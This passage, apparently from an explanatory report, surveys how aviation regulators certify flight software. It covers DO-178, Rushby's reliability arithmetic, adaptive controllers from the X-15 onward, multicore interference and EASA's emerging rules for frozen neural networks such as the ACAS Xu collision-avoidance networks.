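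EASA (2026) attributes the susceptibility to a software update, and the first remedy was to revert to the previous version, L103+. One contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers found it astonishing that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong" (*Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, 2025).

It is not publicly known whether L104 met its requirements. The NTSB's preliminary report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* dates to 29 January 2026, mentions only a concern with the software's design as a possible contributing factor. The recall is an exception to Rushby's pattern if the requirements called for the protection that the new code lacked, but fits the pattern if they did not.

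Ordinary tests could easily miss such a weakness, because they run on computers whose memory works properly. Engineers can flip bits on purpose, but they have to choose which bit to flip and when, and there are soon too many combinations to manage. They might have found the problem sooner by reviewing the new code for critical values that had no backup copy.

### Has software caused a crash?

Mackall defines a software error as a departure from the specification. By that definition, certified flight software still has a clean record after the 737 MAX crashes. If a software failure instead means that a program's commands made a controllable aircraft crash, two airliners have been lost to software failure. Accident investigators don't have to choose between these definitions, because they list many contributing factors. On the MAX, these included the faulty sensor, the assumptions about pilots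 and what Boeing had told crews about MCAS.

The narrow definition works for judging DO-178, which is about correctness. Using it to reassure passengers would be misleading, because they can die just as easily when software correctly implements a mistaken requirement.

### Possible perfection

Rushby uses a broader standard than correctness. He calls software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs, judged against what the requirements should have been. MCAS and the software on Qantas flight 72 were both imperfect by this standard. Rushby credits the idea to Bertolino, Littlewood and Strigini, and uses it to connect DO-178's evidence of correctness with the failure rates that regulators care about.

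A program is either perfect or imperfect, so the probability that it fails has two parts:

P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software never fails, so the first part is zero. If assessors use cautious estimates for the rest, then

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect)

The probability of imperfection can be a degree of belief. In Rushby's slides, it is also the share of programs that would be imperfect if many comparable teams solved the same problem and checked their work equally well.

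British nuclear assessors assume that the software is imperfect and rely on testing. If they accepted that careful development had reduced the chance of imperfection to 1 in 10, tests would have to support a limit of 1 failure in 100 demands rather than 1 in 1,000. A system like Sizewell B's would then need about 460 failure-free demands instead of 4,600.

Aircraft certification puts the whole burden on the other factor. It gives no credit for a low failure rate in imperfect software, so the chance of imperfection itself would have to be below 10⁻⁹. Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves this. Judging from the incidents, he thinks the real failure rate may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test whole systems and aircraft extensively, which could plausibly keep the failure rate of imperfect software below 10⁻³. DO-178B would then have to supply only the rest:

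10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

In his slides, Rushby sets this beside the more flattering reading and admits that he does not know which is true.

All three numbers are rough estimates. The 10⁻⁷ comes from a handful of incidents, and nobody has added up the total flight hours. It also includes failures that killed no one, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophes. The 10⁻³ is a guess about tests that no one designed as a random sample, and the 10⁻⁴ is the 10⁻⁷ divided by that guess. If testing had reduced the failure rate of imperfect software to 10⁻⁵, the same division would give a 1 in 100 chance that the software is imperfect.

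A chance of 1 in 10,000 looks too optimistic. At that rate, the industry would have to write about 30,000 programs to produce three imperfect ones, and it had probably certified far fewer at Level A when Rushby was writing. Flight 72 suggests that his split may be wrong, because its software was imperfect yet caused only one dive in 28 million hours, a rate thousands of times lower than 10⁻³. Flight 72 may not be typical, since the flaw in the MAX caused two crashes within two years of the aircraft's entry into service. Still, imperfect programs may be fairly common, with most of their faults triggered so rarely that a fleet can fly for decades without trouble.

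### Why has the record been good?

DO-178 is one possible reason for the safety record. If its checks work, few coding errors should reach service and most of the remaining problems should come from requirements, which is what the incident reports indicate. But nearly all airliner software has gone through some version of the guidance, so there is no similar group of programs developed without it for comparison. The ATSB also quotes a note in DO-178A, the version in force when Airbus developed the A330, saying that software discipline might not be enough, particularly for flight controls without a mechanical link to the pilot, and that designers might also need redundancy and monitoring. The rest of the aircraft may therefore explain part of the safety record, because it can often survive a software failure.

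Rushby also points out that a few experienced manufacturers build most aircraft systems, and that firms such as Boeing and Airbus have worked closely with their suppliers. Investigators look for underlying causes, and their findings are used in later designs and guidance. After flight 72, according to the ATSB's *AO-2008-070-SI-04* (2011), Airbus reviewed how the A330 and A340 handled every type of data from the faulty kind of unit. It also checked the A320 and A380, and added what it learned to its manual for system designers.

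Learning of this kind began long before flight software. John Downer writes in *Book Review* that in 1929 there was about one fatal commercial accident for every million miles flown. The same rate today would mean over 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Organisations also seem to affect safety when the equipment is much the same. James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, observes that airlines around the world fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews, yet their passengers faced different risks in 1995. Because this evidence is about running an airline, it has little bearing on writing software.

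Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, offers a more radical explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2023). He argues that nobody should be able to achieve the reliability we demand of airliners, because tests and models never match the real world closely enough to reveal every error. Manufacturers achieve it anyway, he says, because they change their designs slowly and accumulate enormous experience in service. By this account, a new airliner is reliable mostly because it differs little from earlier ones. Hongbin Li, in *The Recursive Cycle for Ultra Reliability*, summarises the process as a cycle in which engineers collect data on faults, study the failures and refine the design.

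Earlier aircraft could then supply some of the billion or so hours of evidence that testers cannot, but only insofar as the new design behaves like the old one. In another paper, Downer argues that aviation engineers manage reliability in a way so specific to their field that their success should not reassure anyone about similar calculations for nuclear power.

Each of the three faults arrived with a change to an established design, which seems to support him but proves little by itself, because every fault arrives with some change. The stronger evidence is that two of the older designs handled the conditions in which the new ones failed. The ATSB says that the A320, whose rule stored no earlier value, would not have been significantly affected by the spikes that hit flight 72, and airlines fixed the problem with L104 by going back to its predecessor.

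The A320 is harder for Downer to explain. When regulators certified it in 1988, it was the first airliner with full-authority electrical flight controls, a substantial change. Yet Airbus told the ATSB that its modern types, including the A320, have had a lower accident rate than earlier generations. Downer could reply that Airbus and its predecessors had been increasing their use of digital computers for decades, but then it would be hard to say how large a change would count against his theory.

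### What evidence could separate the explanations?

Researchers could compare successive versions of the same program. If reliability comes mainly from service experience, a new version should cause more problems per flight hour in its first year than the old one did in its last, even though both met the same DO-178 objectives. If reliability comes mainly from meeting the objectives, the two rates should be similar.

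Serious events are too rare to show a moderate difference between versions. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 18 million hours a year in total. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that would produce about two serious events a year. Researchers would have to count smaller problems instead, such as computer resets and false warnings, and assume that versions with more of them also have more serious events.

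Researchers could isolate the effect of safety culture by comparing experienced and inexperienced suppliers that meet the same objectives at the same level. That would also test Rushby's worry about outsourcing. They could isolate the effect of DO-178 by planting known faults in requirements and code and recording which objectives caught them. Most of these studies would need data that manufacturers don't share. Until then, it seems unwise to attribute the whole safety record to any one explanation, or to expect similar results where only one of them applies.

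Between them, the explanations depend on five conditions:

- Designs are stable. A new aircraft resembles earlier ones closely enough for their years of service to count as evidence about it.
- The task is narrow. Airliners all do much the same job, so one set of guidance can suit them all, and engineers can test them in conditions close to those of normal use.
- Engineers know the requirements, or nearly all of them, before the software enters service. DO-178 offers little protection against a requirement that is wrong.
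- Investigators publish what they learn from accidents, and manufacturers and regulators act on it, including on aircraft that have not had the problem.
- Change is slow. Major innovations come 10 or 20 years apart, Rushby says, which gives rare faults time to appear and committees time to revise their guidance. The software inside the aircraft has been changing faster, with its size doubling about every two years.

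## Why did adaptive and nondeterministic software not fit DO-178?

Between updates, every airliner of a type runs the same program that the regulator approved. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour through feedback. If it adapts in flight, it may respond differently after an hour than it did in any test. Engineers were flying adaptive controllers by the end of the 1950s, but airliners still had none more than half a century later. Nondeterministic programs cause a separate problem, because they can behave differently on two runs that start the same way.

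### Settings fixed before flight

A flight controller compares what the pilot has asked for with what the aircraft is doing, and multiplies the difference by a number called a gain to set how far the control surfaces move. Control surfaces have more effect in fast, dense air than in slow, thin air, so a gain that suits a slow climb may make the aircraft oscillate at high speed.

Gain scheduling deals with this by using a table of gains, which engineers choose before flight for a range of speeds, altitudes and configurations. In flight, the computer looks up the ones it needs. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains that in any one flight condition this is an ordinary controller with constant settings. Engineers can therefore check each entry in the table by simulation and flight test. They can also calculate its gain margin, which is how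 far the gain could rise before the aircraft became unstable. But Rushby's slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, say that an aircraft often has as many as 30 sets of gains, that each must be certified, and that the controller must also blend between them.

Jacklin calls gain scheduling partly adaptive. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA by Honeywell and NASA, doesn't count it as adaptive at all, because the controller only picks from settings that engineers worked out beforehand. Jacklin and the study agree that existing methods can verify it.

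Engineers can make such a table only for conditions they can list. An aircraft might lose any part of a wing or tail, and Jacklin points out that covering every kind of damage would take an infinite number of entries. Researchers therefore wanted controllers that could find suitable settings in flight.

### Settings that change in flight

In model-reference adaptive control, the controller includes a model of how the aircraft ought to respond. It compares the model's response with the real one and adjusts its gains to reduce the difference. A simple rule for one gain is

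new gain = old gain + learning rate × error × command

where the error is the desired roll rate minus the actual one.

Suppose an aircraft has climbed into thin air, where its controls have half their usual effect. The pilot commands a roll of 10 degrees per second. If the aircraft responds instantly, its roll rate is the effect of the controls (0.5) times the gain times the command. With a learning rate of 0.01, the gain changes as follows.

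| Updates | Gain | Roll rate (degrees per second) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 9.375 | 0.625 |

The error halves each time, and the gain approaches 2, which is the right value. But if the pilot had commanded 25 degrees per second instead, the first update would have raised the gain to about 4.1 and the roll rate to 52. The second would have made the gain negative, and the aircraft would have rolled the wrong way at 31 degrees per second. Each update multiplies the error by

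1 − (learning rate × effect of controls × command²)

which is 0.5 for the gentle command and about −2.1 for the sharp one. Engineers can't simply work out a safe learning rate from this formula, because it includes the effect of the controls, and the controller is there to cope when nobody knows that effect. They could choose a much lower learning rate to be safe. At 0.001, the rule would handle the sharp command, but it would need about 14 updates to halve the error after the gentle one.

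The learned gain is now part of the program's state. If the aircraft descends into denser air with its gain still at 2, a command of 10 degrees per second will at first produce 20 degrees per second. Two aircraft with identical software can respond differently to the same movement of the stick because they have flown different flights.

The controller may also start adapting to sensor noise in steady flight, because the measurements are mostly noise when the pilot commands almost nothing. Designers can add small disturbances to keep the learning on track, which makes the flight less smooth, or switch learning off when the error is small. Jacklin says such fixes are easy to try in simulation but hard to verify by analysis.

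Some adaptive controllers use a neural network, which has many adjustable numbers called weights. There may be no single correct set to check a network's weights against. Jacklin gives the example of two accelerometers on a wing that measure the same acceleration. A network might average their readings, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or it might have learned weights of 100 and −99. If both sensors read 1 g, both sets give 1 g. If the second sensor then reads 1.01 g, the average is 1.005 g, but the other weights give 0.01 g. A network can therefore give the right output for every input so far and a badly wrong one after a tiny change in the input.

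### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to about 45,000 feet and released. It could reach six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for control surfaces to push against. One of the three X-15s had a Honeywell adaptive control system, which pilots used on 65 flights beginning in December 1961. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights.

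The system raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it again. This was meant to keep the gain close to the highest value at which the aircraft was stable. Designers did not need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics, and the system did not have to measure airspeed. In most phases of flight, pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s, but they preferred it for flights out of the atmosphere, partly because it damped oscillations earlier during re-entry.

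But most of the time, the gain was not at its intended value. Slack in the mechanical controls hid small movements, so the gain could stay at its maximum while the aircraft descended into thicker air. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own inputs could push it too low.

The more dangerous fault appeared when the pilot made a large or rapid command. The control surfaces could not move fast enough to follow it, and the large signals overloaded the electronics and hid the oscillation that should have made the system reduce its gain, so the gain rose instead. The same tail surfaces also controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no surface movement available for roll. On two flights, pilots briefly lost roll control.

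On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15's controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off heading near the top of its flight and went into a spin at Mach 5. The pilot recovered at about 118,000 feet, but the adaptive system then began to oscillate and he could not pull out of the dive. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing him. NASA attributes the loss of control after the spin to the fault in which demands on one axis left no control capacity for the other.

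In a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to reproduce the crash in simulation. They had no flight data from the accident, so they pieced the events together from the radio transcript. They simulated the aircraft and its adaptive system, and cut the effect of the right-hand tail surface by 80% at 80 seconds. The simulated X-15 drifted off its heading, spun and dived, and the adaptive system's gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the pilot's excessive rocking of the wings before the drift or his recovery from the spin.

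They then replaced the old system with a modern adaptive controller that accounted for weakened controls and limits on how far the control surfaces could move. The simulated aircraft completed its flight despite the same fault. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such controllers. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, because they had assumed the 80% loss and tested the new controller on the kind of fault they had designed it to handle. The simulation does show that accounting for weak and limited controls can save an aircraft in at least one case where the 1960s design could not.

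The new controller still used some gain scheduling. It started from fixed settings for ten flight conditions and added its adjustments to them. A later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), also combines scheduled gains with an adaptive controller that accounts for limits on control movement.

### The F-15 and the F/A-18

NASA later flew an F-15 research aircraft with a neural network that added corrections to a conventional controller. Since nobody knew the correct weights, engineers built a monitor called the Confidence Tool, which used the variation in the weights to estimate how well the network was working at that moment.

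*Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) reports results for a 2-degree fault in the left stabilator, a movable tail surface. The monitor's confidence was high and the control errors were small. This is encouraging, but it is a single case in which the network did well. A case in which the network did badly would have revealed more about the monitor, which is meant to give a warning in time.

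NASA also tested model-reference adaptive control on an F/A-18 fighter, sometimes with control-surface failures. Its engineers ran the experimental programs on a research processor, separate from the one that ran the production flight control software. Keeping proven software on board limits the damage an experiment can do, as long as the pilot or a monitor notices a problem soon enough to switch back.

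Flights like these aren't enough to certify a controller. Jacklin notes that research programmes limit the operating conditions and the kinds of adaptation so that they can demonstrate an idea in a reasonable time. A manufacturer seeking certification would have to show that the controller was safe in every condition an airliner might meet.

### What certification takes for granted

Civil certification rests on the idea that a system's correct behaviour must be completely specified and verified before anyone operates it, according to *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA by Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the same assumption and add that the behaviour must be predictable. An adaptive controller's behaviour is difficult to specify completely, to verify before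 operation and to predict.

Correct behaviour is hard to specify for an adaptive controller because it is meant to handle situations that nobody foresaw. Jacklin reviewed 25 topics in DO-178B and marked six as harder for adaptive software, including performance requirements, software requirements and test cases. Engineers can require a conventional controller to have a certain gain margin, but that measure loses its usual meaning when the gain keeps changing, and there was no agreed replacement. It is also unclear how well an aircraft should have to handle after losing part of its tail.

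Engineers also need to predict the result of a test before they run it, or they can't tell whether the software has passed. In the roll example, nobody can say what a command of 10 degrees per second should produce without knowing the current gain, which depends on earlier flying. DO-178B also expects developers to define their tests before writing the code, but designers of adaptive controllers usually find suitable learning rates by trial and error in simulation.

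Verification again involves too many combinations to test. Trying every combination of twenty settings at five values each would take about 95 trillion simulation runs, even without varying the airspeed, altitude or weight, or trying the values in between.

DO-178's coverage rules don't help much here either. A programmer can write the update rule for the gain as one line of code with no branches. A single test with a gentle command would run that line and achieve complete coverage of it, including MC/DC. Yet after a sharp command, the same line produces learned values that make the aircraft roll the wrong way.

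Honeywell's engineers checked this in more detail for the FAA study. They imagined a flight controller that learns all the time but uses what it has learned only when triggered, for example by a pilot's command or a detected failure. They then compared it with the objectives of DO-178C. The table gives some of their findings.

| What DO-178C asks for | Difficulty with the adaptive controller |
|---|---|
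| Requirements worked down into code | Engineers must show that the controller's stability survives each step |
| Enough memory and processing time in the worst case | The worst case may depend on what the controller has learned |
| Tests with normal and abnormal inputs | Testers cannot try every learned value |
| Correct expected results for each test | The result depends on what the controller has learned and whether it is still learning |
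| Structural coverage, including MC/DC | Coverage does not measure how many learned values the tests tried |
| Code that follows the coding standards | Possibly none |

Honeywell did not finish the analysis, and for some objectives the engineers could not decide whether an adaptive controller would be harder to approve.

### Could proofs fill the gap?

A mathematical proof can cover learned values that testers never try. The most common kind uses a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Engineers look for a quantity that is zero when the aircraft is in its intended state and positive otherwise, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If they prove that this quantity never increases, they know that a small disturbance cannot grow into a large one.

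For example, suppose that an error x shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, so that dx/dt = −ax, where a is positive. Engineers can use x² as the quantity, because

d(x²)/dt = 2x × dx/dt = −2ax²

which is never positive. This proof works for any positive a. But if a is 0.001 per second, the error takes more than 11 minutes to halve, which is no use to a crew trying to recover a damaged aircraft.

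Jacklin objects that Lyapunov proofs do not guarantee how quickly a controller learns. He adds that the proofs rely on a mathematical model of the aircraft, which may be wrong after the damage that made adaptation necessary, and that few of the engineers who approve software can follow them. In 2008 he thought such proofs might never give enough assurance for certification, and he expected high-fidelity simulation to play a large part. Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues put more trust in analysis, pointing to L1 adaptive control, a newer method that its designers say guarantees stability even when the controller adapts quickly. NASA had used it in research on an unmanned model of a small airliner.

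Wilkinson and colleagues would also limit the values the controller can learn to a range that engineers have proved safe. In the roll example, keeping the gain between 0.5 and 2.5 would prevent the aircraft from rolling the wrong way. The roll rate could still swing between too low and too high, so engineers would need a monitor that detects this and switches to a conventional controller.

Some developers argued that adaptive software could already meet every item in DO-178B by the usual methods. Jacklin agrees that a manufacturer could write all the required documents. But DO-178B gives no measure of whether the plans in them are good enough. The FAA and its representatives have to decide that, and they had no approved adaptive controller to use for comparison. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, sees this as a general weakness of standards. Because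 standards build on experience, they work well in conservative fields but are likely to work less well where designs change faster than experience accumulates.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that adaptive systems would need no major change to the regulations, since DO-178C and its supplements already accept proofs. But no manufacturer could have made use of this in 2016 because, as they acknowledge, nobody yet had a way to group learned values so that one test could stand for many, or to measure how much of the range the tests had covered.

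### Adaptive does not mean nondeterministic

Most adaptive controllers are deterministic, according to Jacklin's slides, but the environment they learn from is not. Honeywell's engineers describe their example controller as deterministic as long as its starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully known. The roll example meets that definition, because starting with a gain of 1 and giving the same commands in the same conditions produces the same numbers every time. Still, people often call adaptive software nondeterministic, and Rushby's slides list the lack of a "deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm" among the obstacles to certifying it.

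Rushby is also right about the fixed algorithm, since the relation between the stick and the control surfaces changes during the flight. Adaptation and nondeterminism need different remedies. When an adaptive controller misbehaves, engineers can replay the fault if they recorded the controller's learned values and inputs. They can't count on being able to replay a fault in a nondeterministic system, such as the AFTI/F-16's unsynchronised computers.

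Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a program whose tasks share memory and may access it in a different order on each run. They add that no physical system is entirely free of randomness, and that randomness matters only if it noticeably affects behaviour. The exact timing of one step in a calculation may vary a great deal, but this is usually harmless if the whole calculation finishes before its deadline.

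### Programs that share a chip

Multicore processors made this a practical problem for certification. A multicore chip has several processing units, or cores, which can run different programs at the same time. The cores usually share some memory and the connections to it. If two cores need the same memory at once, one has to wait, so a program can be slowed down by an unrelated program on another core.

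Suppose a flight control program takes 6 milliseconds when it runs alone and must finish within 10. It reads from shared memory 20,000 times in each cycle. If a program on another core can delay each of these reads by up to 150 nanoseconds, the total delay is

20,000 × 150 nanoseconds = 3 milliseconds

and the program still finishes in 9. With three other cores, each causing the same delay, it could take 15 milliseconds and miss its deadline. The delay varies from run to run, so ordinary tests may never produce the worst case.

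EASA published guidance on multicore processors in 2022 as AMC 20-193, and the FAA followed in 2024 with AC 20-193. Manufacturers must identify the ways programs on different cores can interfere with one another, called interference channels, and either prevent the interference or show that its effects are acceptable. They must also verify that every program works correctly and has enough time to finish when all the software is running on the final hardware. If they can show that the system keeps the programs properly separated in both time and memory, they may verify each program on its own.

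With this approach, engineers don't have to test every order in which the cores might use the memory. If the programs exchange data only in controlled ways, interference affects only how long a program takes to produce its answer, and engineers can compare the longest possible time with the deadline. They can make the test harsher by running programs on the other cores that do nothing but use the shared memory. Even then, the longest time they measure may not be the longest possible, so they need to understand the chip well enough to add a sensible margin.

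Adaptive control has no equivalent of the deadline, because learning changes the controller's output itself. Whether a particular gain is safe depends on the aircraft's speed, altitude and damage, and on the pilot's next command.

### Do airliners need adaptive control?

Jacklin reported in 2008 that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight controllers for civil airspace, apart from gain-scheduled ones. Wilkinson and colleagues reported in April 2016 that no commercial aircraft had used the kinds of adaptive controller they studied. Military use had gone further, with Boeing, for example, using adaptive control in its production of the JDAM, a guided bomb. Jacklin noted that some failures may be tolerable in restricted military airspace, but not in civil flying.

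Rushby doubts that airliners need adaptive control for emergencies. Its supporters often cite the DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City after losing all its hydraulics and the Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder moved fully to one side. He says building a better aircraft would have been preferable in both cases. Engineers would also need to state their assumptions about damage before they could certify how a controller deals with it, and he thinks it is almost impossible to state useful ones.

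Conventional software can also do some of what adaptive software does. Jacklin describes an autopilot for small aircraft made by Cirrus, with a button that levels the wings. This function can recover the aircraft from a roll of 75 degrees and a pitch of 50 degrees, and the FAA certified it as part of the autopilot, a tool for the pilot.

Rushby finds adaptive control more attractive for everyday efficiency. An adaptive controller could fine-tune the handling within safe limits, and a simple certified controller would take over whenever the aircraft approached them. The certified controller would have to be safe but wouldn't have to handle well, so it might need far fewer than 30 sets of gains. This would give up the original purpose of adaptive control, because after serious damage the certified controller might be the wrong one to trust. Rushby suggests crews could switch the protection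 off as a last resort, but he thinks pilots would never use a manual switch and an automatic one would be impossible to certify.

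## How do aviation regulators now propose to approve trained neural networks?

Regulators begin by ruling out learning in flight. The developer trains the network on the ground and then fixes its weights. Aircraft run that version until the regulator approves a new one. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which tells applicants what to expect before formal rules exist, covers only models "frozen" by the time of approval. The FAA likewise distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI and will start with the learned kind, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

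Two copies of a frozen network stay identical even if their aircraft fly different flights. The network also normally gives the same answer to the same input, because it is a fixed series of calculations. *WG-114*, a web page of the European standards group EUROCAE, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, but Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Bezzecchi and colleagues are mostly right about frozen networks. Graphics processors, which often run neural networks, are an exception because they may not carry out their steps in the same order each time.

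### Behaviour that comes from data

Freezing a network does not explain why it behaves as it does. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A network that finds the runway in a camera image instead relies on a long list of weights, none of which individually has anything to do with runways. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a planned industry standard, acknowledges that the network's low-level design cannot be traced directly to the aircraft's requirements.

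Structural coverage fails too. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every neuron takes part in every calculation, so one test can achieve 100% coverage. DO-178 also relies on finding code that no requirement calls for, but an unwanted behaviour in a network is not a separate block that someone could find and delete. For example, a network that had learned to recognise runways partly by the grass beside them would pass every test at a green airfield but might fail in a desert.

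### A collision-avoidance table in 45 networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how far mathematics can help. It uses another aircraft's position and the movement of both aircraft to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Engineers calculated the advisories in advance for a grid of situations and stored them in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is large for an aircraft computer.

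Researchers trained neural networks as an experimental replacement for the table. They used 45, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), six layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs that score the advisories. That comes to 13,305 adjustable numbers per network. At four bytes each, all 45 networks take up

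45 × 13,305 × 4 ≈ 2.4 million bytes

or about a thousandth of the original table.

Engineers can compare the networks with the table at every point on the grid. But real aircraft are nearly always between those points, where the comparison cannot rule out a bad advisory.

### Proving what a network will do

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given pattern of which neurons output zero and which do not, the whole network reduces to linear formulas, so a solver can check every input that produces that pattern at once.

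For example, take a network with two neurons, one input x between 0 and 10, and the output

y = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3)

Three short calculations show that y never exceeds 2, even though x can take infinitely many values. If x is below 1, both neurons are off and y is 0. If x is between 1 and 3, only the first neuron is on, so y is x − 1, which is at most 2. If x is above 3, both are on and y is exactly 2.

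An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, which allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids going through them all. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems, so that it treats a neuron's on and off cases separately only when necessary. The table gives some of the results.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
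|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
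| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Found a counterexample | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. No known method is guaranteed to solve an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size (for instance, as its square or cube). The proof concerns the worst case, and tools have become much faster on the cases engineers care about. In the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, the best tools settle nearly all the standard ACAS Xu questions within about two minutes each. By 2025 the competition also included image classifiers with millions of parameters.

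But proofs about large networks are usually narrower. The ACAS Xu proofs cover whole regions, such as every situation with an intruder straight ahead. For an image classifier, a typical proof shows that the answer stays the same when the pixels of one picture change slightly. Engineers can define "straight ahead" as a range of angles, but they have no formula for "a picture with a runway in it". In 2024, EASA called formal methods promising, though apparently limited to such local checks. Such a proof doesn't cover other pictures, so regulators need other evidence.

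### Stating where the network may work

EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the network is meant to work and for which it is approved. For a runway camera, the domain might include the time of day, visibility, height and angle of approach, image brightness, and blur from vibration. The permitted range for one condition can depend on another, so the network might have to work in low sun only when the air is clear.

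The domain then determines what data the developer must collect. EASA wants developers to know where the data came from, how accurate the labels are, and whether the data cover the domain and represent it fairly. Developers divide the data into three separate sets: one to train the network, one to choose between versions, and one for the final test. If they change the network after a poor result on the final test, they may need a new test set, because they have used the old one to improve the design.

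No data set can cover every combination of conditions, and even a single combination can produce endless different images. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, explains that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Even if engineers cannot trace an output to a requirement, they can tell whether the network was built for the conditions in which it produced that output.

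This works only if the developer has listed the right conditions. In the desert example, the list would have needed to include the ground beside the runway. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA for giving only limited guidance on how to derive the network's domain from assumptions about the whole system. Defining the domain poses a similar difficulty to writing requirements under DO-178, since both depend on someone thinking of the condition that matters.

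### What the test data can support

EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may do on new data than on the data it learned from. One way to get a bound is to use a large, independent test set. With n independent test cases, a developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than

observed error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

For 10,000 images, the second term is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images.

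If the network makes no mistakes on 10,000 images, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.03% on its error rate. But a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so even this result is compatible with about 11 wrong answers an hour. The system can ignore an isolated wrong answer by comparing it with the answers for neighbouring images, but successive images look similar, so the errors are likely to come in runs.

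The bound also depends on the images in service resembling those in the test. EASA therefore expects developers to record data in operation and watch for drift, where operating conditions gradually stop matching the training data.

### Moving the network onto the aircraft

Developers train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to run on aircraft hardware, which may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid repeating all the checks after conversion. Suppose a position estimate must be within 10 metres of the truth, and the trained network was never more than 8 metres off in testing. If the aircraft's version never differs from the trained one by more than 2 metres on the test inputs, it also meets the requirement on those inputs.

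That argument is sound, but it carries over only what the tests established. The two versions could still differ more on an input outside the test set.

### How much the AI may decide

EASA sorts applications by how much authority the person keeps. The table follows the summary EASA (2026) gave a conference of aviation authorities in September.

| AI level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with a user and no link to decisions |
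| 1 | Supports a person who makes the decisions |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

EASA's 2024 paper covers AI Levels 1 and 2, which are separate from DO-178's lettered software levels. EASA says it will not initially accept trained networks at software Level A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

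The exclusion makes the statistical problem much easier. Major failures are allowed at a rate of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that a system meets that limit takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 test rigs could run in about four months. For catastrophic failures, it would take 3 billion hours. Europe's proposed method may well be adequate where it applies, but that would not show that it could be extended to the most critical software.

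EASA (2026) went further in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released in June for comment until 12 August. This draft adds AI Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. According to the blog post, the draft would also let applicants reduce the required assurance by one level if they showed that the AI made flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. That would be a notable change because regulators have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents.

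### Where the rules stand

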